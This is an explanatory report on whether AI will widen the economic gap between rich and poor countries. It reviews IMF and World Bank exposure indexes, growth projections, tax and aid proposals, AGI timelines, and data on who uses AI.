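In his influential October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He was less sure that AI would reduce poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix than scientific problems. His "dream scenario" for developing countries, which he did not expect to happen by default, was economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technologies. Such growth would multiply a country's output about sixfold in ten years.

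Amodei's later writing puts more weight on the dangers. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that he expected "powerful AI" within one or two years but mainly proposed transparency laws as a first step, which seemed too slow for his own timetable. In June he published his next major essay and announced proposals on testing advanced models and on job losses, which he said Anthropic intended to back with substantial funding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes an economic framework for preparing workers and sharing AI's financial benefits broadly.

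### Would the gains cross borders?

Without new policies, the gains would probably go mainly to rich countries. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports an IMF exercise in which about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed a world where AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. The exercise produced informed opinions rather than model results. Participants expected growth to rise everywhere, and most in advanced economies. They also expected manufacturing to return to rich countries, which would need fewer migrants and have more political reason to keep them out. That would close one of the main routes by which young Africans could benefit from growth elsewhere.

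Governments would also find it harder to raise money by taxing work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can collect in labour taxes:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of output when workers receive 60% of income to about 9% when they receive 10%. Taxing capital instead is also difficult, because AI companies can move their software rights and the resulting profits to low-tax countries.

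Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. The country where people use the AI would collect it, even if the computers were elsewhere. Cloud companies would check token counts and report them to the government. Users who run models on their own machines would be harder to tax. Some languages need more tokens for the same sentence, so tax rates would have to be adjusted to avoid penalising their speakers.

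A token tax would raise little where people use little AI. If 100 million people each spent $5 a year on AI, a 10% tax would bring in $50 million, or 50 cents a person. The tax would also miss some of the most important losses. If an American bank replaced call-centre workers in Manila with AI, the Philippines would collect nothing, because the bank would be using the AI in the United States. The proposal also exempts AI that businesses use as an input.

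Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries with the leading AI companies could veto such taxes, and recent history supports the concern. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to let each country tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from customers there. The treaty has never taken effect, because it needs American ratification. The same agreement included a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which many countries have adopted. But in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American-based companies from the tax's main cross-border rules. India scrapped its 6% tax on online advertising in 2025, while seeking a trade deal with the United States.

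Shared ownership would give poor countries a claim on profits wherever companies earned them. Norway has used its oil money to buy about 1.5% of all shares in the world's listed companies. But at a 5% return, a country would need $20,000 of shares per person to replace $1,000 a year in lost wages, far more than most poor countries could save. Buying early might help, since $100 of shares would grow to about $6,300 in 25 years if they returned 18% a year. But investors already pay high prices for AI companies, so returns could be much lower even if the technology succeeds.

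Companies could also promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company pledged a fifth of its annual profits above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.1 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $180 billion. The promise would cost nothing today, so a company could easily make it, but could also easily revise it before any payment is due. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019 and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the non-profit kept a stake of about 26%. A pledge would be much more reliable if it were a binding contract that named the recipients.

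Foreign aid to poor countries has been large and has sometimes worked very well. The US government credits its HIV programme, PEPFAR, with saving about 25 million lives. But donors have rarely given as much as they promised. The UN set a target of 0.7% of national income in 1970, and in 2024 rich donors gave an average of 0.33%, or about $212 billion. That is roughly $31 for each person in developing countries. Several of the largest donors have since cut their aid budgets. If AI made donor countries ten times richer and they gave the same share, aid would rise to about $310 a person at today's population. This would pay for a lot of health care, but it would not replace wages in most countries.

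### When this might happen

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Combining the experts' 80% chance with their median date implies about a 40% chance of this by 2050.

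The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could meet this definition without being able to lay bricks or harvest maize. It could also be too expensive to replace anyone in a poor country. Full automation there would require better robots and lower prices, and could come many years later.

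Many people who work on AI expect it much sooner. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, participants at the IMF's workshop heard that parts of the technology industry consider eight to ten years a conservative estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier, whereas only one did so in 2025. AI has also progressed faster than some of the survey's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

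Other researchers think the arrival date is the wrong focus. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being a separate kind of being. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. Even if AI quickly designs new medicines, for example, patients must wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to find out whether testing can safely become faster.

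Their view is partly reassuring for poor countries. If rich economies took 30 years to automate instead of 15, Latham-Proença's estimate of the welfare lost over 25 years would fall by 60%. But slow institutions could hold poor countries back for longer. A health ministry that takes five years to approve a diagnostic tool, for example, would keep its patients waiting even if the tool were free. If the delay in adopting AI were 20 years instead of ten, the estimated loss would rise by nearly a quarter.

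## Exposure indexes and economic projections

Most economic forecasts for the next ten years assume AI much like today's, not machines that can do everything. Economists usually begin by working out which jobs AI could affect in each country. They then estimate how much cheaper the work would become, and some lower the estimated gains for countries that are badly placed to use AI. Nearly all these forecasts show rich countries gaining more, but that finding depends heavily on how economists measure exposure and what they leave out.

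### From tasks to countries

The World Bank measures exposure with an index built by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and NASK, a Polish research institute. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the method. The two organizations took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, surveyed 1,640 workers about how far generative AI could automate such tasks, had experts check the results, and used an AI model to help score the full list. The scores measure what seems technically possible, regardless of cost.

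Each occupation then receives an average score and a measure of how much its task scores vary. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an accounts clerk's four tasks score 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. A hotel manager scores 0.8 for emails, 0.7 for rosters, 0.2 for calming angry guests and 0.1 for inspecting rooms. The clerk's average is 0.65 with little variation, so AI could take over most of the job. The manager's is 0.45 with a lot of variation, so AI is more likely to help with some tasks while a person does the rest. The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four gradients on this basis. Jobs in gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation, and jobs in 3 and 4 lean towards automation.

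A country's exposure is the share of its workers who are in exposed occupations:

E = Σ sᵢxᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i, and xᵢ is 1 if the occupation is exposed and 0 if it is not. Gmyrek and colleagues had detailed job data for 50 countries. For the others, they had data only on broader occupational groups, so they used the detailed breakdown from a similar country. Their results cover 135 countries, and the World Bank's version covers 137.

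Because each occupation's exposure score, xᵢ, is the same in every country, exposure differs between countries only because their people do different jobs. Rich countries employ many clerks, accountants and programmers, while poor countries employ many farmers and labourers. About 32% of workers in high-income countries are in exposed occupations, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate, those in gradients 3 and 4. In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men have such jobs, compared with fewer than 3% of either in low-income countries. Jobs that AI could augment are spread much more evenly across countries.

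Other indexes rank occupations similarly. The World Bank compared six measures and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This is only limited reassurance, because most of them rely on similar task lists and on judgements about what AI can do, so they could share the same mistakes. The percentages also depend on the cutoff researchers choose. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, cites an index that counts an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median. By that measure, 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The order is the same as in the ILO's index, but the higher figures do not mean that the IMF's economists think AI can do twice as much.

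### The same job in different countries

People with the same job title probably don't do the same work everywhere. A clerk in Warsaw may spend the day on spreadsheets, while a clerk in a small Ghanaian town stamps and files paper. Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries did much less analysis and problem-solving, even in highly exposed occupations. Standard exposure scores therefore probably overstate how much AI could change work there.

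The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because the surveys from poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and covered only urban workers. So many answers were missing that Gmyrek and colleagues inferred people's tasks from how much they used computers. Computer use rose between survey rounds, so the overstatement may be smaller now.

People also need an internet connection to use most AI tools. In Mali, 12% of workers are in exposed occupations but only about a tenth of them are online, so just 1.2% of the workforce is both exposed and online. In Switzerland and Singapore about a third of workers are in exposed occupations, and all of them are online. Shop assistants account for a similar share of jobs in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of Poland's have internet access, compared with only 4.3% of Guinea-Bissau's.

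Workers whose jobs AI might automate are much better connected. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13% have such jobs, and 72% of those are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the disruption sooner than the benefits. Their measure covers access at home or on personal devices, which is a rough guide to access at work, where a shop assistant might use the owner's phone. An employee's own connection matters even less in export work. If an American bank automates its customer service, a call-centre worker in Manila is affected with or without internet at home.

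*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) allows for such differences by scoring 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies. An AI model judged whether existing technology could take over a substantial part of each task at a reasonable cost under local conditions. The technology included robots and ordinary software, which the ILO left out. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Replacing American conditions with local ones changed 43% of the judgements from "exposed" to "not exposed" in low-income countries, compared with 7% in high-income countries.

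The AI model may have given some countries low scores simply because it recognised them as poor. Garg and colleagues tested this by using the scores to predict how firms use technology. The local scores predicted firms' technological sophistication better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. These results are good evidence that local conditions matter, but the European test provides little evidence about South Sudan. The task list is also American, so it probably misses much of what people do in informal work.

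### The IMF's preparedness index

The IMF's preparedness index covers 174 countries and has four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour market policies, and regulation and ethics. For each part, IMF economists take several indicators from official statistics and opinion surveys, put them on a common scale and average them. The total runs from 0 to 1, so each part can contribute up to 0.25. The United States scores 0.77, emerging markets outside China average about 0.50, and the IMF's low-income group averages about 0.35. The low-income group is furthest behind the United States in skills and digital infrastructure.

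Poor countries score badly because nearly everything in the index costs money or takes decades to build. The index measures general development as much as readiness for AI, so it cannot easily show whether a country would benefit more from AI-specific policies or from better schools and power supplies. Averaging also hides bottlenecks. A country could score 0.05 for infrastructure and still reach 0.40 overall with moderate scores elsewhere, even though most of its people could not get online and good data-protection laws would not help them use AI.

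### If AI reaches manual work

The gap in exposure between countries would change greatly if AI and robots could plant crops, lay bricks and sew shirts. The World Bank has modelled a scenario in which AI extends to routine manual work and three quarters of occupations are exposed by 2035. In that scenario, the exposed share of jobs in developing countries rises from roughly a sixth today to more than half. If machines could eventually do every job, technical exposure would be 100% everywhere and could no longer be used to rank countries.

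But employers in poor countries might not buy the machines. Garg and colleagues find that robots and other machinery account for only about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries, compared with about 25% in high-income ones. Ordinary rule-based software, such as a payroll program, accounts for more than half in low-income countries. This fits the example of the $50,000 robot in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. Malawi's score on an index of technical possibility would rise as soon as the robot worked well, but might not rise for years on an index that accounted for cost.

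Estimates of China's exposure vary widely with the measure used. IMF economists rate it as less exposed than rich countries because many of its people work in factories, where generative AI can do little of the work. Garg and colleagues rank it highest in the world because they count industrial machinery, which China has the capital and infrastructure to use. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that AI could make factory robots more productive than their job-based measure implies. Advances in physical AI would therefore probably help manufacturers in middle-income countries well before they reached most African farms.

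### From exposure to growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed an influential way to turn exposure into a growth estimate in 2024. He used a result called Hulten's theorem, which applies to small cost savings in a competitive economy:

productivity gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of American wages. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, so it would affect 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut the labour cost of the affected tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of those tasks' total cost, so that cost would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

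Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with more optimistic numbers. They put the exposed share at 60%, the profitable share at 50% and the labour saving at 40%. With labour at about 57% of costs, the gain is 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

The method can also give a rough estimate for a poor country. The table assumes that the poor country's exposed share is half the rich country's, in line with the ILO's figures. In one row, low wages also reduce the share of tasks for which AI is profitable.

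| Case | Exposed share | Profitable share | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Acemoglu's numbers | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Poor country, half the exposure | 10% | 23% | 27% | 0.33% |
| Poor country, half the exposure and low wages | 10% | 10% | 27% | 0.14% |
| Rich country, Aghion and Bunel's numbers | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Poor country, half the exposure | 30% | 50% | 40% | 3.4% |

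The projected gains depend much more on which economists' assumptions are used than on differences in exposure. Under Aghion and Bunel's assumptions, the poor country gains five times as much as the United States does under Acemoglu's. But the gap between rich and poor also grows, from about 0.3% of output to 3.4%. More powerful AI always widens the gap in calculations like these, because each country's gain is proportional to its exposure.

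The table may understate the poor country's exposed share. Acemoglu's calculation requires the exposed share of wages, but the ILO counts jobs, and office workers in poor countries earn much more than most other people. If 10% of workers are in exposed jobs and earn twice as much as everyone else, they receive 18% of all wages. That would bring the poor country's gain close to the American gain if AI were equally profitable there.

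Acemoglu's inputs also look dated. The 27% saving is the average from two early experiments, one of which used ChatGPT 3.5. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models behind most recent progress. But he also argued that AI would save less on tasks that depend heavily on context, and adjusting for this lowered his estimate to about 0.53%. The method also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

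### The IMF's projections

Cerutti and colleagues used exposure and preparedness to estimate AI's effect on the whole world economy. They assumed that AI raises productivity in each region by:

gᵢ = g_b × (PᵢEᵢ / P_bE_b) × Aᵢ

The productivity gain is g, P is preparedness, E is exposure and A is access to AI technology. The letter i marks the region and b marks a benchmark country. The main scenarios assume every region has full access, so A is 1. The American productivity gain over ten years is 1.5% in the low scenario and 4.3% in the high one. The gains then feed into a model of the world economy that includes investment, trade and exchange rates.

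| Region | Preparedness | Rise in output after ten years, low scenario | Rise in output after ten years, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
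| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia and others | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income group | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. The gap is slightly smaller in their regional figures, where the American gain is twice that of the low-income group and the European gain is about 1.6 times as large. The low-income group also includes countries such as Bangladesh and Nigeria, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Most of the poorest countries are in the "rest of the world" group, and the American gain is about two and a half times that group's gain.

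These differences would not change the ranking of countries much. If American output per person is 20 times that of a poor country, gains over ten years of 5.4% for the United States and 2.7% for the poor country would raise the ratio to about 20.5. The poor country could make up for that by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for other reasons. The IMF's figures therefore support the claim that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but only slightly unless AI turns out to be much more powerful than the IMF assumes.

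The formula implies a wider gap in productivity gains than the model projects in output. With exposure figures of 26% and 60%, the low-income group would get about a fifth of the American productivity gain, but its output rises half as much as American output, probably because trade and investment pass on some of the benefit. In the model, services such as health care become cheaper in rich countries and those countries' currencies weaken, which makes their exports more affordable elsewhere.

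In another scenario, poorer countries other than China have only half the access to AI, for instance because of restrictions on chip exports. Their gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain is then more than three times the low-income group's. Better preparation helps, but large gaps between regions remained when Cerutti and colleagues raised the low-income group's preparedness score to 0.48.

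The model has a serious weakness as a test of the AI divide, because it assumes that exposure can only bring gains. A region with many call-centre workers receives a larger productivity boost than one with many farmers, even if foreign clients are about to replace the call-centre workers with AI. The model also leaves out two of the main ways a poor country could lose, because it has no unemployment and no foreign owners to collect the profits.

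In Che and colleagues' model of Asia, developing economies adopt AI later than advanced ones, but better schooling and reforms that raise productivity bring adoption forward and increase the gains from it. The gap between countries is temporary in their model, but even a temporary delay could cause a lasting loss. In a World Bank model of Poland, the country never recovers the income it loses by adopting AI late.

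### Growth scenarios from the World Bank and UNDP

The World Bank reports an extension of Acemoglu's method to 52 countries. Expected productivity gains are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones, because more jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI and more people there already use it.

These gains would arrive while growth is slowing. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the World Bank estimates that the world economy's potential growth, the rate it can sustain without overheating, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s. If recent trends continue, it will be about 2.2% this decade. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies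 reach only 1.3%.

In the most optimistic scenario, AI would slow convergence. Ten years of growth at these rates would raise developing countries' output relative to that of advanced economies by about 33% without AI and about 13% with it. Populations also grow faster in developing countries, so income per person would catch up even more slowly. The World Bank (2026) calls the exercise illustrative.

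UNDP's growth estimate for poorer countries is much more optimistic than its warnings would suggest. In December 2025 it estimated that AI could add around two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific if the region used it well. The World Bank's best case adds 0.8 points in developing economies, and Cerutti and colleagues' high scenario adds about 0.3 points in emerging Asia. UNDP bases its case for divergence on the combination of slow adoption and early disruption that Schellekens describes, rather than on a growth projection.

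Business owners in poorer countries are optimistic too. In a World Bank survey, formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand expected AI to raise their productivity by an average of 11% over the next three years, compared with 7% among American firms. In a scenario of rapid progress, they expected 21%, compared with 8% among American firms. These figures are only expectations, and they leave out the informal businesses where most people in poor countries work. Still, they are a reason to doubt that low preparedness scores capture everything that matters to a firm.

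### The adoption gap in 2035

The World Bank separately projected how many people will use AI. It assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve like that of the internet and reaches 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% in developing ones by 2055. Under these assumptions, adoption in developing countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. The Bank considers this its most likely scenario and concludes that AI will probably increase inequality between countries.

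The gap widens largely because, in the projection, both groups follow S-curves and one starts later. It grows while the leaders are on the steep part of the curve and shrinks once they approach the top. Under the Bank's assumptions, it would be 20 points in 2055, smaller than today. A gap of 46 points in 2035 could still do lasting harm if it gave early users a lead in customers or skills that latecomers could not close. These figures measure use, and the Bank does not translate them into income.

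The starting point is also uncertain. The usage data run only to May 2025, according to Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*. The data cover only ChatGPT, so they greatly understate chatbot use in China, where most people choose other chatbots.

The Bank also argues that adoption matters more than technical progress. In its fastest adoption scenario, use in developing countries grows nearly 20-fold by 2035, while rapid technical progress raises exposure only fourfold. This comparison is misleading because use starts from a much lower level, which gives it more room to multiply. Technical progress also speeds adoption by making AI more useful. A chatbot that understands a farmer speaking a local language will attract people who had no use for one that could only write English emails.

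### Is the "moderate" scenario too slow?

The World Bank considers "moderate" technical progress most likely. In that scenario, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed to AI become exposed each year, leaving 78% of them unexposed after ten years. By 2035, 25% of jobs in developing countries are exposed, or just over 30% if their workforces also move into skilled services as those of today's rich countries did. In the advanced scenario, 10% of the remaining occupations become exposed each year, leaving 35% of them unexposed after ten years.

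The moderate rate is plausible for farming and construction. AI would need large advances in robotics to affect most of those jobs by 2035, and progress in software does not guarantee those advances. For office work, the scenario looks too slow, or at least measures the wrong thing. By May 2026, one AI model could complete software tasks almost as long as forecasting experts had expected for the end of the year. Such progress hardly changes the number of exposed occupations, since programmers were already exposed, but it moves AI from helping with part of a job to doing most of it.

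This could matter a great deal in poor countries, where AI would currently augment most exposed jobs. Suppose 15% of jobs are exposed, with 12% in gradients 1 and 2 and 3% in gradients 3 and 4. If better AI moved half of the jobs in the lower gradients into the higher ones, automation exposure would triple to 9%. Total exposure would still be 15%, so the Bank's scenario would show no AI progress.

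Faster progress would also raise growth projections, from Acemoglu's estimate towards Aghion and Bunel's, because cheaper and more reliable AI would be profitable to use for a larger share of tasks and would save more on each. Poor countries would gain more than the cautious forecasts imply but would probably fall further behind rich ones.

### When low exposure reflects poverty

A country may have low exposure because it has few of the skilled workers whom AI could help or replace. Growth estimates based on exposure then count little of the gain from AI supplying the missing skills. In a hypothetical district, 10,000 farmers each produce $1,000 a year and a single agronomist earns $3,000. If AI did all of the agronomist's work for free, it would save $3,000, or 0.03% of the district's output. But if AI gave every farmer advice that raised their output by 2%, the gain would be $200,000. A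 calculation like Acemoglu's would include the $3,000 but omit nearly all of the $200,000, because the index does not class farming as exposed.

The World Bank's hopes for poor countries rest mainly on gains of this kind, so low growth estimates from exposure indexes are not strong evidence against those hopes. The 2% in the example is invented, though, and only trials with actual farmers can show whether AI advice raises harvests.

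Low exposure also offers less protection than it seems to. The ILO warns that even small-scale automation could destabilise vulnerable sectors where workers have little legal protection or digital access (UN News, 2025). The exposed jobs are often among the best a poor country has. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed occupations, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth. Losing half of those jobs would barely change Kenya's unemployment rate, but it could seriously damage exports, tax revenue and graduates' prospects.

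Exposure indexes do not count the jobs a country never gets. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people, especially women, a way into secure employment. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could close this route in poorer countries before it becomes widely available, much as automation and foreign competition limited their factory jobs. If AI kept clerical work from growing in a country, the country's exposure score would stay low, even though its young people would miss out on the office jobs that were available to earlier generations elsewhere.

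## Data on who uses AI and who controls its supply

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries. This gap is far larger than the one in exposure indexes, which measure where people could use AI.

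These percentages cover only internet users. About 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access, so roughly one person in 500 there was using ChatGPT.

### How researchers count users

The World Bank's estimates use website traffic data from Semrush, a marketing software company. They count internet addresses rather than people. Someone in Oslo who opens ChatGPT at home, at work and on a phone may count three times, which inflates the figures for rich countries. In poor countries, mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, which lowers the figures there. Website data can also miss people who use the phone app.

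China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, is the largest omission from the World Bank's count. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 46% of the country's internet users. Roughly half the people in upper-middle-income countries live in China, so including them would probably raise that group's share from 5.8% to more than 20%. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the Chinese one covers every generative AI product and the World Bank's covers only ChatGPT. Still, the biggest gap in use may be between upper-middle-income countries and poorer ones, rather than between rich countries and all the rest.

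AI companies can count their own customers more precisely, but they cannot see who uses a competitor. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The ratio was about 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. India still had the second-highest total use, after the United States. More than half of India's use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that much of it came from the software industry. OpenAI reported in the same month that ChatGPT use was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A country that grows faster from a low base can still fall further behind. If use rises from 1% to 3% in one country and from 25% to 35% in another, the gap between them grows from 24 to 32 percentage points.

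Microsoft publishes the most regular international figures, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with Windows users who share diagnostic data and find how many visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They multiply this by the estimated share of people with a computer or tablet, then add phone users:

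u = d + md − md²

Here d is the share of people who use AI on a computer or tablet, and m is the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. The last term corrects for counting people twice if they use AI on both kinds of device. If 20% of people have a computer and 30% of those people use AI on it, d is 6%. If m is 1.5, then 9% use AI on phones, and subtracting the overlap gives a total of about 14.5%.

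The method is weakest in the poorest countries because, where most people have only a phone, it extrapolates from a better-off minority with computers. Misra and colleagues also set a minimum for device access, because their formula would otherwise give some countries implausibly low figures. Eight east African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, share a single estimate because each has too little data. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

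Estimates of AI use in poor countries vary several-fold. Microsoft's regional figures for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa reached almost 13% at most in June 2025, well above what the World Bank's ChatGPT data would suggest. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that use is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The sources all show much lower use in poor countries than in rich ones, but a government would have to survey its people to learn whether 2% or 10% of them use AI.

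### How fast the gap is growing

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the Global South. The second-quarter figures in the table come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
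|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap did grow in percentage points. But use rose by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the period, so the ratio between them barely changed. Both groups would be expected to show this pattern early on if they followed similar S-shaped curves and the South started later, as in the World Bank's projections to 2035. A year of data cannot show whether the South will eventually catch up.

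Countries with higher incomes generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But in June 2025, Jordan (25.4%) and Costa Rica (25.1%) were almost level with the United States (26.3%) despite their lower incomes. South Africa and Thailand have fairly similar incomes per person, yet in the first quarter of 2026, use was 23.1% in South Africa (IT-Online) and only 12.4% in Thailand (InfoQuest, 2026). Some of these differences may reflect who owns a Windows computer, but they suggest that income alone does not determine how quickly people take up AI.

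In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to this uneven growth. It warned that AI's rapid spread could worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for responsible development, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members in February despite American objections. The warning is a judgement about existing research, so it adds expert support for the concern but no new measurement of the gap. The panel could also help poor countries by checking international usage figures, since most come from companies that sell AI and few governments have the staff to check them.

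### Use and depth of use in firms

A person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a company that runs its accounts with AI may both count as users. To measure how extensively firms use AI as well as whether they use it, the World Bank surveyed firms in six developing countries and the United States in 2026. The samples were 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and 392 in the United States. The survey asked about chatbots, which respond to a person's questions, and about AI agents or automated workflows, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves. The combined figures for developing countries give each of the six equal weight.

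| Firm size | Chatbot, United States | Chatbot, developing countries | Agent or automation, United States | Agent or automation, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 42% | 14% |
| All surveyed firms | 34% | 20% | 24% | 10% |

American firms were 1.7 times as likely to use a chatbot and 2.4 times as likely to use agents or automation. Among firms with at least 20 workers, American firms were 3 times as likely to use agents or automation. The gap was much smaller among small firms. A bakery in Nairobi can use the same chatbot as a bakery in Ohio, but a large company that wants AI to process its invoices needs digital records, compatible software and people who can connect the two.

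The gap may matter more for productivity than the number of chatbot users, because firms get more from a technology when they reorganise their work around it. It resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that older technologies arrived in poor countries long before people there used them intensively. A single survey cannot show whether firms in poor countries are moving from chatbots to automation more slowly or started later.

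Even among firms in Nigeria that keep mainly handwritten records, 21% use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on phones. More than three quarters of the firms surveyed in the six developing countries already used messaging apps, social media and standard office software, and many could therefore adopt a useful new tool quickly.

The results for single countries are less certain, because a figure of 20% from 360 firms has a margin of error of at least four percentage points. More importantly, the survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers, in manufacturing, construction and services. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The survey therefore leaves out market traders and smallholders, who probably use AI less than the firms in the table.

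### What keeps people from using AI

Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 show how many people each barrier to using AI might exclude. Of every 100 people in the Global South, 89 have electricity, 66 use the internet, 48 have basic digital skills and 15 use AI. In the Global North, the figures are 98, 90, 70 and 28. If internet use in the South rose to the North's level and the share of the South's internet users who use AI stayed the same, AI use there would rise from 15% to about 21%, closing almost half of the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online.

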